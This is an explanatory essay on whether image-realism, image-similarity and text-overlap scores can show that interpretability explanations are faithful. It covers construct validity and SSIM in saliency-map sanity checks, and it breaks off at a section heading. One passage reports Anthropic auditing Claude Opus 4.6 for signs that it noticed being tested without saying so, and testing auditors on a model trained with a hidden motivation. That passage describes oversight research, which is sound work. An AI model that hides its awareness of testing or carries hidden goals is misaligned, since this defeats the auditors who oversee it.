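# Whether image-realism, image-similarity and text-overlap scores can show that an interpretability method is faithful

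## What interpretability methods claim and why they are scored on looks and wording

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through millions or billions of numerical operations that nobody wrote by hand, and an engineer can learn very little by reading the numbers directly. Interpretability methods translate part of this computation into a form people can understand, such as a heatmap, a picture or a piece of text. That result is the explanation, and the network it describes is the target model.

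Every explanation makes a claim about its target model that could be false, so researchers who propose a new method need evidence that its explanations are right. Many report scores that other fields developed for other purposes, such as measuring how realistic a generated image looks or how closely a machine-written caption matches a human one. Whether these scores can provide that evidence depends on what the explanations claim.

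### What the explanations look like

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an input. If a phone app identifies the bird in a photo as a robin, the map might highlight the red breast. This is a claim that those pixels mattered most for the app's answer.

A feature visualization is about part of the network rather than a particular photo. It is a synthetic image that a computer adjusts step by step until a chosen unit of the network responds strongly. For a unit that responds to car wheels, the image might be a field of dark rings.

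Counterfactual images are edited copies of an input on which the target model changes its decision. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives a verbal example: the bank would have granted your loan if your income had been 10,000 higher. With images, software might add grey hair to a portrait until a network that sorts faces by age switches from "young" to "old". The claim is that the decision depended on the hair, but the edit may also have changed the skin, which could explain the switch instead.

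The other explanations are texts. A neuron description is a short phrase for what makes a unit active, such as "names of weekdays". Usually a person or a language model writes it after looking at the inputs that activated the unit most. A written reason accompanies a single decision, for example "this is a cardinal because it has a red crest and a black face".

The newest kind comes from activation verbalizers, language models that turn another model's activations (the numbers it computes at some layer for a given input) into text. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to rhyme it with "rabbit" before writing the second line. Although easy to read, such texts are hard to check. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods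 Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that some of them may reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the target model's.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Swapping the two labels gives a useful running example, a classifier that predicts "husky" because of the snow and makes no use of the dog.

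Suppose two methods explain one of the classifier's correct answers. The first produces a map that highlights the ears and muzzle, or a sentence saying that pointed ears mark the animal as a husky. This explanation is convincing because a person would identify a husky the same way. The second method highlights the snow and not the dog. Its explanation looks like a malfunction, but it is correct because the classifier relies on the snow.

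*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The ears are a plausible but unfaithful explanation, while the snow is a faithful one that most viewers find implausible. Written reasons can easily be plausible without being faithful. If a developer trains a text generator on reasons that people wrote, the generator learns to produce similar sentences, but nothing in that training ties them to what the classifier computes.

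Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will always fail to match the model on some inputs. A user needs to know whether it is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs.

Plausibility depends on the audience. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their wolf classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that marked the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. So these students accepted the odd-looking explanation, presumably because they knew that classifiers pick up accidental patterns. The experiment was small, but it gives good reason to think that a faithful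 explanation can inform people. It didn't test whether they can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, because no group saw a wrong but attractive map.

### Why faithfulness is hard to score

Ribeiro and colleagues knew the right explanation because they had planted the fault themselves, but normally nobody knows it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the subject, points out that checking an explanation against the truth would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation is supposed to provide. Anthropic reports the same difficulty with texts about activations, which can't be checked directly because nobody knows what a given activation encodes.

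Asking people to rate explanations does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. They would exclude both human ratings and human-written "gold" answers from faithfulness tests, because both measure what people think the model should do.

Examining the explanation more closely does not settle the question either. The map that marks the snow could come from a good classifier and a faulty explanation method, or from a classifier that relies on snow and a method that works. The map that marks the ears could mean that the classifier and the method both work, or that both are faulty. Dembinsky and colleagues make this point with two heatmaps of a bird, and add that the worse outcome is for a user to trust a flawed model more.

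For a long time, much of the field relied on examples. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual explanations that look reasonable and that the researchers may have cherry-picked. Of the 312 papers, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a study with people. A score averaged over thousands of explanations improves on anecdotal evidence in at least one respect, because it is harder to cherry-pick. Researchers have a further reason to use such a score if they can compute it without knowing the right explanation.

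### The borrowed scores

The scores in question are these:

- SSIM, the structural similarity index, takes a reference image and an altered copy and returns a number for how alike they are in brightness, contrast and structure; Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, built it to predict how good a distorted picture looks to people.
- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, takes a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones and returns a distance between the batches, where lower means more alike; Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to judge image generators.
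- CLIP-based scores take an image and a text and return how well the two match; Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built the score of that name to grade image captions without a human-written caption for comparison.
- BLEU and ROUGE take a machine-written text and one or more human-written references and return how much wording they share (roughly, BLEU penalizes wording that the references lack and ROUGE penalizes reference wording that the machine text lacks); researchers built BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for automatic summaries.
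- BERTScore takes the same kinds of text as BLEU but compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to the words, so that a paraphrase can still score well; its purpose is to grade machine-written text in general.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which uses one network for images and another for text. CLIP maps both to vectors in the same space, and training moves the vectors of matching images and captions close together and those of mismatched ones apart.

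Most of these scores are substitutes for human opinion. Wang and colleagues say that asking viewers is the only correct way to measure the quality of pictures meant for viewers, but that it is usually too slow and expensive, so they designed a score to avoid the expense. CLIPScore is also inexpensive to run. Hessel and colleagues used it to grade about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

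The designers of these scores tested them as measures of images and captions. Wang and colleagues compared SSIM with people's ratings of 344 compressed images. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with people's ratings of captions. Heusel and colleagues damaged images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and confirmed that FID rose as the damage grew. These tests are sensible for that purpose, but none involved a target model that someone was trying to explain.

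In the husky example, suppose a method outputs "it has pointed ears and a thick coat", and a researcher computes BLEU between that sentence and one that a person wrote about the same photo. The calculation doesn't involve the classifier. If the researcher kept the sentence but switched to a different classifier that does rely on the ears, the sentence would go from false to at least partly true, but its BLEU score would stay the same. SSIM is a partial exception because it compares whatever two images a researcher supplies. If these are heatmaps for two different outputs of one target model, the score does depend on the model, through the design of the experiment.

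Nauta and colleagues reached a similar classification when they catalogued how papers evaluate explanations. They group twelve properties of a good explanation, the Co-12, by whether they concern the explanation's content, its presentation or its user. Faithfulness is a content property, which they call Correctness. They file FID under "Perceptual Realism", a way of measuring Composition, which is a presentation property and concerns how an explanation conveys something rather than what it conveys. They file BLEU and ROUGE under "Alignment with Domain Knowledge", which measures Coherence, a user property that corresponds to plausibility. Because BLEU and ROUGE also track how fluent people find a text, they count indirectly towards Composition as well. SSIM appears only as a measure within other tests, such as one that checks whether heatmaps for different outputs differ.

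None of these scores appears under Correctness. Most of the tests listed there change the input or the model. Researchers delete the supposedly important pixels and record the change in output, or scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes too. The review stops at 2020, before CLIP, so it does not cover CLIP-based scores. BERTScore against a human-written reference would presumably belong with BLEU, since it makes the same comparison but accepts looser matches.

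Nauta and colleagues warn that agreement with domain knowledge does not test correctness, using the example of the husky and the snow. The warning matters because Coherence, their term for this agreement, was one of the two properties that papers measured most often. Of the papers that introduced a method, 73 measured exactly one of the twelve properties, often Coherence.

### When the explanation is supposed to find a fault

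This matters little in practice if a model works the way people expect. If the classifier really uses the dog, a faithful map will highlight the dog, and a plausibility score will rank it above a map that highlights the snow. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, work through the combinations and find that problems arise when the model does something strange. A faithful explanation then looks strange too and gets a low score, while an unfaithful one may get a high or low score depending on what it shows.

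They demonstrate this with a linear model that recognizes handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution is its weight times its brightness, so the exact explanation is known. They graded that explanation with the pointing game, which checks whether the pixel with the largest contribution lies inside a box around the digit. It passed 100% of the time. Then they altered the weights on the top left pixel so that it contributed most and added the same amount to every digit's score. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was still exact, but the pointing game result fell to 0%. One could object that a good explanation should leave out this pixel because it doesn't affect which digit the model chooses. That is a fair dispute about what faithfulness should cover, but checking whether a pixel lies inside a box doesn't help resolve it.

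Wang and Wang conclude that the purpose of explanations is to find mismatches between a model and people's expectations. A developer who examines a classifier for hidden faults wants to discover, for example, that it relies on snow to identify huskies. If she has chosen her explanation method by how well its output agrees with human descriptions of huskies, she has selected against the methods that would reveal this. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible result there, since it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

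AI developers now use explanations to find faults in their own language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its verbalizer while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to look for signs that the model detected that it was being tested but did not mention it. In a separate trial, Anthropic gave automated auditors a model that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors with the verbalizer identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it. Anthropic could check the answers in that trial because it had trained the motivation in, but an audit of a new model has no known answer to check against. The verbalizer sometimes invents details of the text that the model was reading, which an auditor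 can catch by checking the text. Invented statements about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch, so Anthropic tries to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

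## Deciding what a score would have to show

Suppose a paper reports that a new interpretability method scores better than other methods on BLEU or FID and concludes that it is more faithful. To judge that conclusion, a reader needs three things written down, and has to write them herself if the paper omits them. The claim is the statement about the target model that an explanation conveys, such as "this classifier answered 'husky' because of the snow". The construct is the property the researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, here faithfulness. The operationalization is the concrete procedure that stands in for the construct, such as computing BLEU against a human-written sentence.

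It is easy to mistake a measure for the thing it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American health care, where software selects patients for programs that offer extra help to those with the greatest care needs. Nobody can observe need directly, so developers predicted each patient's future costs instead. Costs rise with need, but they also depend on access to care, and Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. A model could therefore predict costs very well and still underestimate Black patients' needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black.

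Agreement with human-written text could mislead in the same way whenever the target model does something that people don't expect.

### Making the claim specific

The claim is usually the hardest part to write down, because explanations rarely state it. A heatmap that highlights snow could mean that the classifier would change its answer if the snow disappeared, that the snow alone would be enough for the answer "husky", or only that the network represents the snow somewhere, which is a much weaker claim. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that researchers can often read information out of a network that the network doesn't use for its prediction.

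Madsen and colleagues, who train language models with labelled internal concepts, separate causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. In their example, an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation could state exactly how much this variable contributed to an output and still mislead a reader about what the variable encodes. A paper about text descriptions of neurons therefore has to specify whether it is testing the description of what activates the neuron, the neuron's effect on the output, or both.

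Researchers who build tests for language models often skip this kind of work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They treat a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon (such as reasoning) to a task, a metric and finally a claim. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were open to dispute. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate, and the review did not cover explanations. Still, it suggests that a score's popularity at good conferences is weak evidence that anyone has validated it.

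Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as their worked example. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but find it less clear what the scores mean as evidence of logical reasoning. Going from "these images look realistic" to "these images show what the neuron computes" takes a considerably larger inference than going from GSM8K scores to logical reasoning.

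### Construct validity and its parts

Construct validity is how well evidence and argument support reading a score as a measure of a given construct. The idea comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for traits like anxiety, where no single observation settles how much of the trait a person has. They imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating only needs to report the correlation. If she says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to address rival interpretations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case an economic threat should produce different results. She also needs to show that the test correlates with other signs of anxiety but not with signs of ambition.

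So we can ask whether FID is valid only after saying what it is supposed to be evidence of. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, makes the general point that validity is a property of a score's interpretation and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. FID's designers gathered evidence for interpreting it as a measure of damage to images, and that evidence doesn't carry over to other interpretations. Jacobs and Wallach add that construct validity is always a matter of degree.

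Psychologists have sorted the relevant evidence into several kinds, and each can be applied to faithfulness.

Content validity requires an operationalization to cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. A measure can fail by leaving out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, or by responding to things outside it, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. BLEU against a human-written reason fails in both ways when it is used to measure faithfulness. It leaves out the target model, and the score changes if the explanation has "thick coat" where the reference has "dense fur". Averaging over thousands of explanations won't fix this, because it shrinks only random errors and these are systematic. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade text, treats random errors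 as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insist that these other measures should work as differently as possible, because two similar procedures can agree by sharing the same errors. Good scores on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are close to one result reported three times, since all three compare the same sentences with the same references. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with unvalidated measures can give a false sense of security. For example, two tools for predicting reoffending will probably agree if both count arrests as crimes, and this agreement hides the flaw they share.

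Discriminant validity, conversely, requires that a score not follow a different construct too closely. Campbell and Fiske point out that failing this requirement alone can invalidate a test. Their classic case is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated at .23 to .31 with one another and at .29 to .48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was no sign that it measured a separate ability.

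Evidence for a faithfulness score should show that it doesn't just measure plausibility. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if creativity is independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (.40²) of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. By the same arithmetic, if faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated in a set of explanations, and a supposed faithfulness score correlates .80 with people's ratings of plausibility, then at least 64% of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant to faithfulness. To collect such a set, a researcher needs some target models that do strange things, like the classifier that relies on snow. With well-behaved models, faithful explanations also tend to be plausible, so a high correlation with plausibility would prove little about which property the score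 measures.

A score has criterion validity if it agrees with an outside standard. Psychologists call this validity concurrent if they measure the standard at about the same time as the score, and predictive if they measure it later. The best concurrent standard for faithfulness is planted ground truth, where researchers built the mechanism into the model and so know the right explanation. A predictive standard might be whether the classifier later fails on photographs of huskies on grass, as the explanation implies.

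However, a standard is only useful if it is better than the score it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl describe checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. They see no reason to assume that the rating is correct and that only the drawing test needs checking. A human-written explanation has a similar problem as a standard, or a worse one, because its writer looked at the photograph and never examined the classifier.

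Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use a score. Jacobs and Wallach list it as its own aspect of construct validity, while Messick objects to treating it as a separate type, because consequences are part of what a score means. School districts that judged teachers by changes in students' test results encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Developers who compete on a plausibility score will presumably tune their methods to it too, and any connection the score had to faithfulness may then disappear. Messick distinguishes bad consequences that come from an invalid score from unwelcome ones that come from a valid score, so a good faithfulness test does not become less valid because it shows that a popular method fails.

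All of this evidence gets stronger when researchers deliberately change something and check whether the score responds as it should. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, training a text generator on more human-written reasons will probably raise its BLEU score without making its sentences more faithful. For faithfulness, changing the target model is often the most informative test.

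### Faithfulness in three parts

Some existing measures do involve the target model, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight of them in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega; s)]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $e$ is the explanation, and $s$ is a score that the target model assigns, such as its probability for "husky". The rest of the formula has three parts:

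- $\nu$ determines the comparisons. Each comparison $\omega$ pairs the original input with an altered one.
- $\ell$ is the assessment, which takes the model's scores on the two inputs and returns how well they fit the explanation.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation, usually an average, which turns the assessments into a single number.

In the husky example, the comparisons might be copies of the photo in which grass, sand or pavement replaces whatever the heatmap highlights. The assessment could be the drop in the classifier's probability for "husky", and the aggregation could be the mean. Suppose the probability starts at 0.95. If the heatmap highlights the snow, replacing it might lower the probability to 0.20 on average, for a faithfulness of 0.75. If the heatmap highlights the ears, replacing them might lower the average only to 0.93, for a faithfulness of 0.02.

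Measures that make different choices for the three parts can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model with four input features and three competing explanations of one output, and three published measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) each rank a different explanation first. They argue that this kind of disagreement arises mostly because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness that leaves some choices open, rather than because they have rival ideas of it or measure the same quantity with different errors. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a set of highlighted words could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that they are sufficient for it.

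If that is right, the choice of measure should depend on what people will use the explanation for. Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would split the joint effect into 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

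The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility, and arguably inaccurate if it means the things most worth correcting. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the setting fully determines which meaning is right. They argue that someone has to choose a meaning and defend that choice, and that applying a formula isn't enough.

They also set conditions on what counts as a version of the functional. Comparisons can't depend on extra queries to the model, and the aggregation can use only the assessments. The other two conditions matter more for borrowed scores. The assessment must depend on the target model's own score for the original input, the altered input, or both, and the explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment. BLEU against a human-written sentence fails the first of these two because it doesn't involve the classifier, and a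 classifier's accuracy fails the second because it doesn't involve the explanation.

The functional covers only explanations of single outputs that assign importance to input features or select some of them, and only tests that don't retrain or otherwise alter the target model. Shanklin and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might work for counterfactual explanations but don't carry it out. The functional doesn't cover neuron descriptions, feature visualizations or the output of activation verbalizers.

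### Exchanging the target model

Shanklin and colleagues wrote their conditions for translating existing faithfulness measures into the functional. They don't apply these conditions to image-generation or captioning scores, so the argument that follows is an inference from the condition on the model's scores, not one of their results.

The sentence about pointed ears kept its BLEU score when the classifier changed. The same holds for any score $B(e, r)$ computed only from an explanation $e$ and a reference $r$, where the reference is human-written text or a collection of natural photographs. As long as $e$ and $r$ stay fixed, changing the target model can change the explanation's faithfulness but not its score, so the explanation will pass any given threshold for both models or for neither. Such a score can't, by itself, measure a relation between the explanation and the model.

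This argument has a precedent in psychology. Researchers in the 1950s measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the results depended on attributes of the judge that affected how he perceived anybody, so the results couldn't count as evidence that he understood the particular person he had observed. This conclusion followed from how the scoring worked and didn't require a new experiment.

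The argument also applies beyond heatmaps and highlighted words, since it depends only on faithfulness being a relation between an explanation and a model. It doesn't apply when the reference comes from the target model. For example, a researcher might use a CLIP-based score to compare a neuron's description with the images that activated the neuron most. A different model would have supplied different images, so the score could change.

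A good reply is that in practice nobody holds the explanation fixed, because interpretability methods produce explanations from the target model. If a developer changes the model and runs the method again, she may get a new explanation and a new score. So the score could depend on the model indirectly, and it might rise and fall with faithfulness across methods even though its formula doesn't include the model. Indirect measures can work very well. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. A rising column of mercury doesn't look anything like heat, but people first trusted it because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and it became a far better measure than touch.

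This reply is correct, but it makes the score's validity an empirical claim that must be tested against an independent criterion. People could check thermometers against melting points and the pressure of gases. A researcher who defends BLEU as an indirect measure of faithfulness likewise needs to check it against cases with known answers.

Those cases also have to include the ones that matter. Imagine 100 husky classifiers, of which 95 rely on the dog and 5 rely on the snow, and three methods that each explain one decision by every classifier. A perfectly faithful method highlights the dog 95 times and the snow 5 times. A dog detector ignores the classifier and highlights the dog every time. A noisy method highlights the dog in 20% of cases and the snow in 20%, whichever the classifier uses, and irrelevant objects in the rest. Now score each method by how often it highlights the dog, as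 a human annotator would:

| Method | Agrees with the annotator | Correct about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful method | 95% | 100% |
| Dog detector | 100% | 95% |
| Noisy method | 20% | 20% |

Across the three methods, agreement with the annotator correlates with correctness at .99. A paper could report this as strong validation even though the score ranks the dog detector, which is wrong about all five faulty classifiers, above the faithful method. The correlation is high because the score separates noise from sensible pictures, so it can help discard very bad methods but not choose between two that both produce sensible ones. Someone who wants explanations for finding faults should ask for the correlation among serious methods on models with known faults, which would be negative in this example.

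### Three roles for a borrowed score

So far we have discussed using the scores only to compare an explanation with a reference. The same formulas can also be used in tests that do involve the target model, so readers can't tell from "we used SSIM" or "we used CLIP" which kind of test a paper used.

A score that compares an explanation with a human or natural reference provides direct evidence about plausibility, realism or fluency. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework developed at the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, separates plausibility from faithfulness, which it calls fidelity. In its case study, the researchers applied two heatmap methods to a network that looks for lesions in synthetic mammograms. One method's heatmaps overlapped much better with the lesions, which they report as higher plausibility. Because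 the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They couldn't infer from this which parts of the image the network had used, since a detector can find a lesion partly from the tissue around it.

A score can also be used to compare outputs in a test that changes the model. For example, a researcher makes a heatmap for a photo, scrambles the model's parameters, makes a second heatmap for the same photo, and compares the two using SSIM. If the heatmaps are nearly identical, the method is ignoring much of what the model learned. The evidence comes from changing the model, and SSIM only measures how much the heatmap changed. Another distance measure could also work if it picks up the differences that matter. Such a test is better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones, because a heatmap can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

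The test has to change the model, though. Lago and colleagues also use SSIM to compare heatmaps, but they vary the input by lowering the simulated radiation dose or rotating the image, which tests consistency. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would score very well when the dose changed, even though it would be useless as an explanation.

In the remaining role, a score predicts activations. Suppose a neuron's description is "car wheels". A researcher can use CLIP to rate how well "car wheels" matches each of several thousand images, treat the ratings as predictions of how strongly the neuron will respond, and then compare them with its real activations. Replacing the target model with another would change the real activations, and so the result. Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness follows the same steps. An explanation should predict how the output changes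 under an intervention, and the prediction should match the observed change to within a stated tolerance. Prediction tests are also affected by the weaknesses of whatever makes the prediction. If CLIP is bad at recognizing some texture, an accurate description of a neuron that responds to this texture will get a low score because of CLIP's weakness, not because the description is wrong.

### Questions to put to a paper

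A reader can put the following questions to any paper that offers a score as evidence of faithfulness.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What does each explanation claim about the target model? | A statement that could turn out false, and the inputs it covers |
| Which construct is the score for? | A definition that separates faithfulness from plausibility and realism |
| If someone exchanged the model but kept the explanation and the human or natural reference, could the score change? | The step at which the model's own outputs or activations enter the calculation |
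| If it could not change, why believe that it tracks faithfulness? | Results on models with known mechanisms, including some that people would find strange |
| Does the score compare with a reference, measure a distance inside a test, or predict activations? | For a distance, what the researchers changed; for a prediction, the real activations they compared it with |
| What else could raise the score? | Controls for wording, style and image quality, and the correlation with plausibility ratings |
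| Could the difference between methods be chance? | The sample size and an uncertainty estimate |
| What will people decide on the basis of the score? | Evidence from the kind of model and the kind of fault that the decision involves |

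## Using SSIM to check saliency maps

SSIM perhaps belongs in faithfulness research more than any other borrowed score, because it can measure how much a saliency map changes when researchers scramble the target model's parameters. But it measures this less well than one might expect, mostly because of its formula.

### The formula

To compute SSIM, software slides a small window over two images and compares the patches at each position. For a patch $A$ from one image and the matching patch $B$ from the other,

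$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1+\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

- $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the means, the average brightness of each patch. The first fraction compares them.
- $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, which are larger when the pixels within a patch differ more from one another.
- $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance. It is positive when the pixels that are brighter than average in one patch tend to be brighter than average in the other, near zero when the patches are unrelated, and negative when one resembles a photographic negative of the other.
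- $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) gives the common choices $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. For pixels between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is 0.0009. The second fraction combines the contrast and structure terms, which are separate in the original definition. Identical patches score 1, and the score for a whole image is the average over all windows (*DSSIM*, 2022). A pixel's value in a saliency map is its importance, so SSIM compares which parts of an image two maps highlight and how strongly.

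### The parameter randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the test that scrambles a network's parameters, the numbers set during training. They pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photo without using any model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Their test works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained model.
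2. Replace the parameters of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Recompute the map for the same image.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example with SSIM.
5. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained layer remains.

Low similarity counts as a pass. The randomized model is a negative control. Randomization removes the information that the method is supposed to use, so a valid score should fall.

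The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and randomized it in 17 stages. Besides SSIM, Adebayo and colleagues computed a similarity of outlines and a rank correlation, which is high if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. These were their verdicts:

| Method | How it makes a map | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class | Pass |
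| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Pass |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the photo, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Fail |
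| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Fail |

In the two mixed cases, a bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several stages, and SSIM stayed high. However, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the calculation distinguished positive from negative importance.

Some of the failures were severe. Adebayo and colleagues used Guided Backpropagation to make two maps of the same X-ray, one from a network that estimates children's ages from their bones and one from that network with entirely random parameters. The maps were almost indistinguishable. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could fit only by memorizing the training images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

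Using SSIM is legitimate here because the test changes the model. But Adebayo and colleagues can't have based every verdict on it, because they counted GradCAM as a pass even though it clustered at the top of the SSIM results with the two methods that failed.

### Why noise gets such good scores

Take one patch of two maps, one from the trained model and one from the randomized model. Suppose that the means are equal and both variances are 0.04. The first fraction is then 1, which leaves

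$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+0.0009}{0.0809}$$

If the method outputs new random noise every time, the covariance is about zero and SSIM is 0.0009/0.0809, or 0.011, which is nearly a perfect pass. If another method's map keeps part of its structure, with a covariance of 0.02 (a correlation of 0.5), SSIM is 0.0409/0.0809, or 0.51, which looks like a failure. Neither score depends on whether the map was right about the trained model.

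Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a general version. They fix the mean of each patch and assume that the covariance isn't negative. Under these conditions, a map with zero covariance minimizes the expected absolute value of SSIM, and the minimum is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The proof is that the first fraction can't exceed 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ is at most $\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$, and the second is smallest when $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero. If the covariance can be negative, noise may no longer give the lowest possible score, but it still gives a very low one. Replacing SSIM with rank correlation or mean squared error doesn't help much, since Binder and colleagues prove similar results for both.

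Adebayo and colleagues had in effect already observed this. To check that high SSIM values mean something, they compared random noise with gradient maps for 50 images and found an average SSIM of 0.00027. High values are therefore meaningful, but a method that outputs only noise would have scored better than every method they tested.

This matters for real methods because gradients in deep networks can look a lot like noise. Neighboring pixels may get very different gradients for reasons that have little to do with the prediction. The plain gradient's good result in 2018 may therefore reflect sensitivity to the model, noisiness, or both, and SSIM can't distinguish these explanations.

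### Why a faithful map should partly survive

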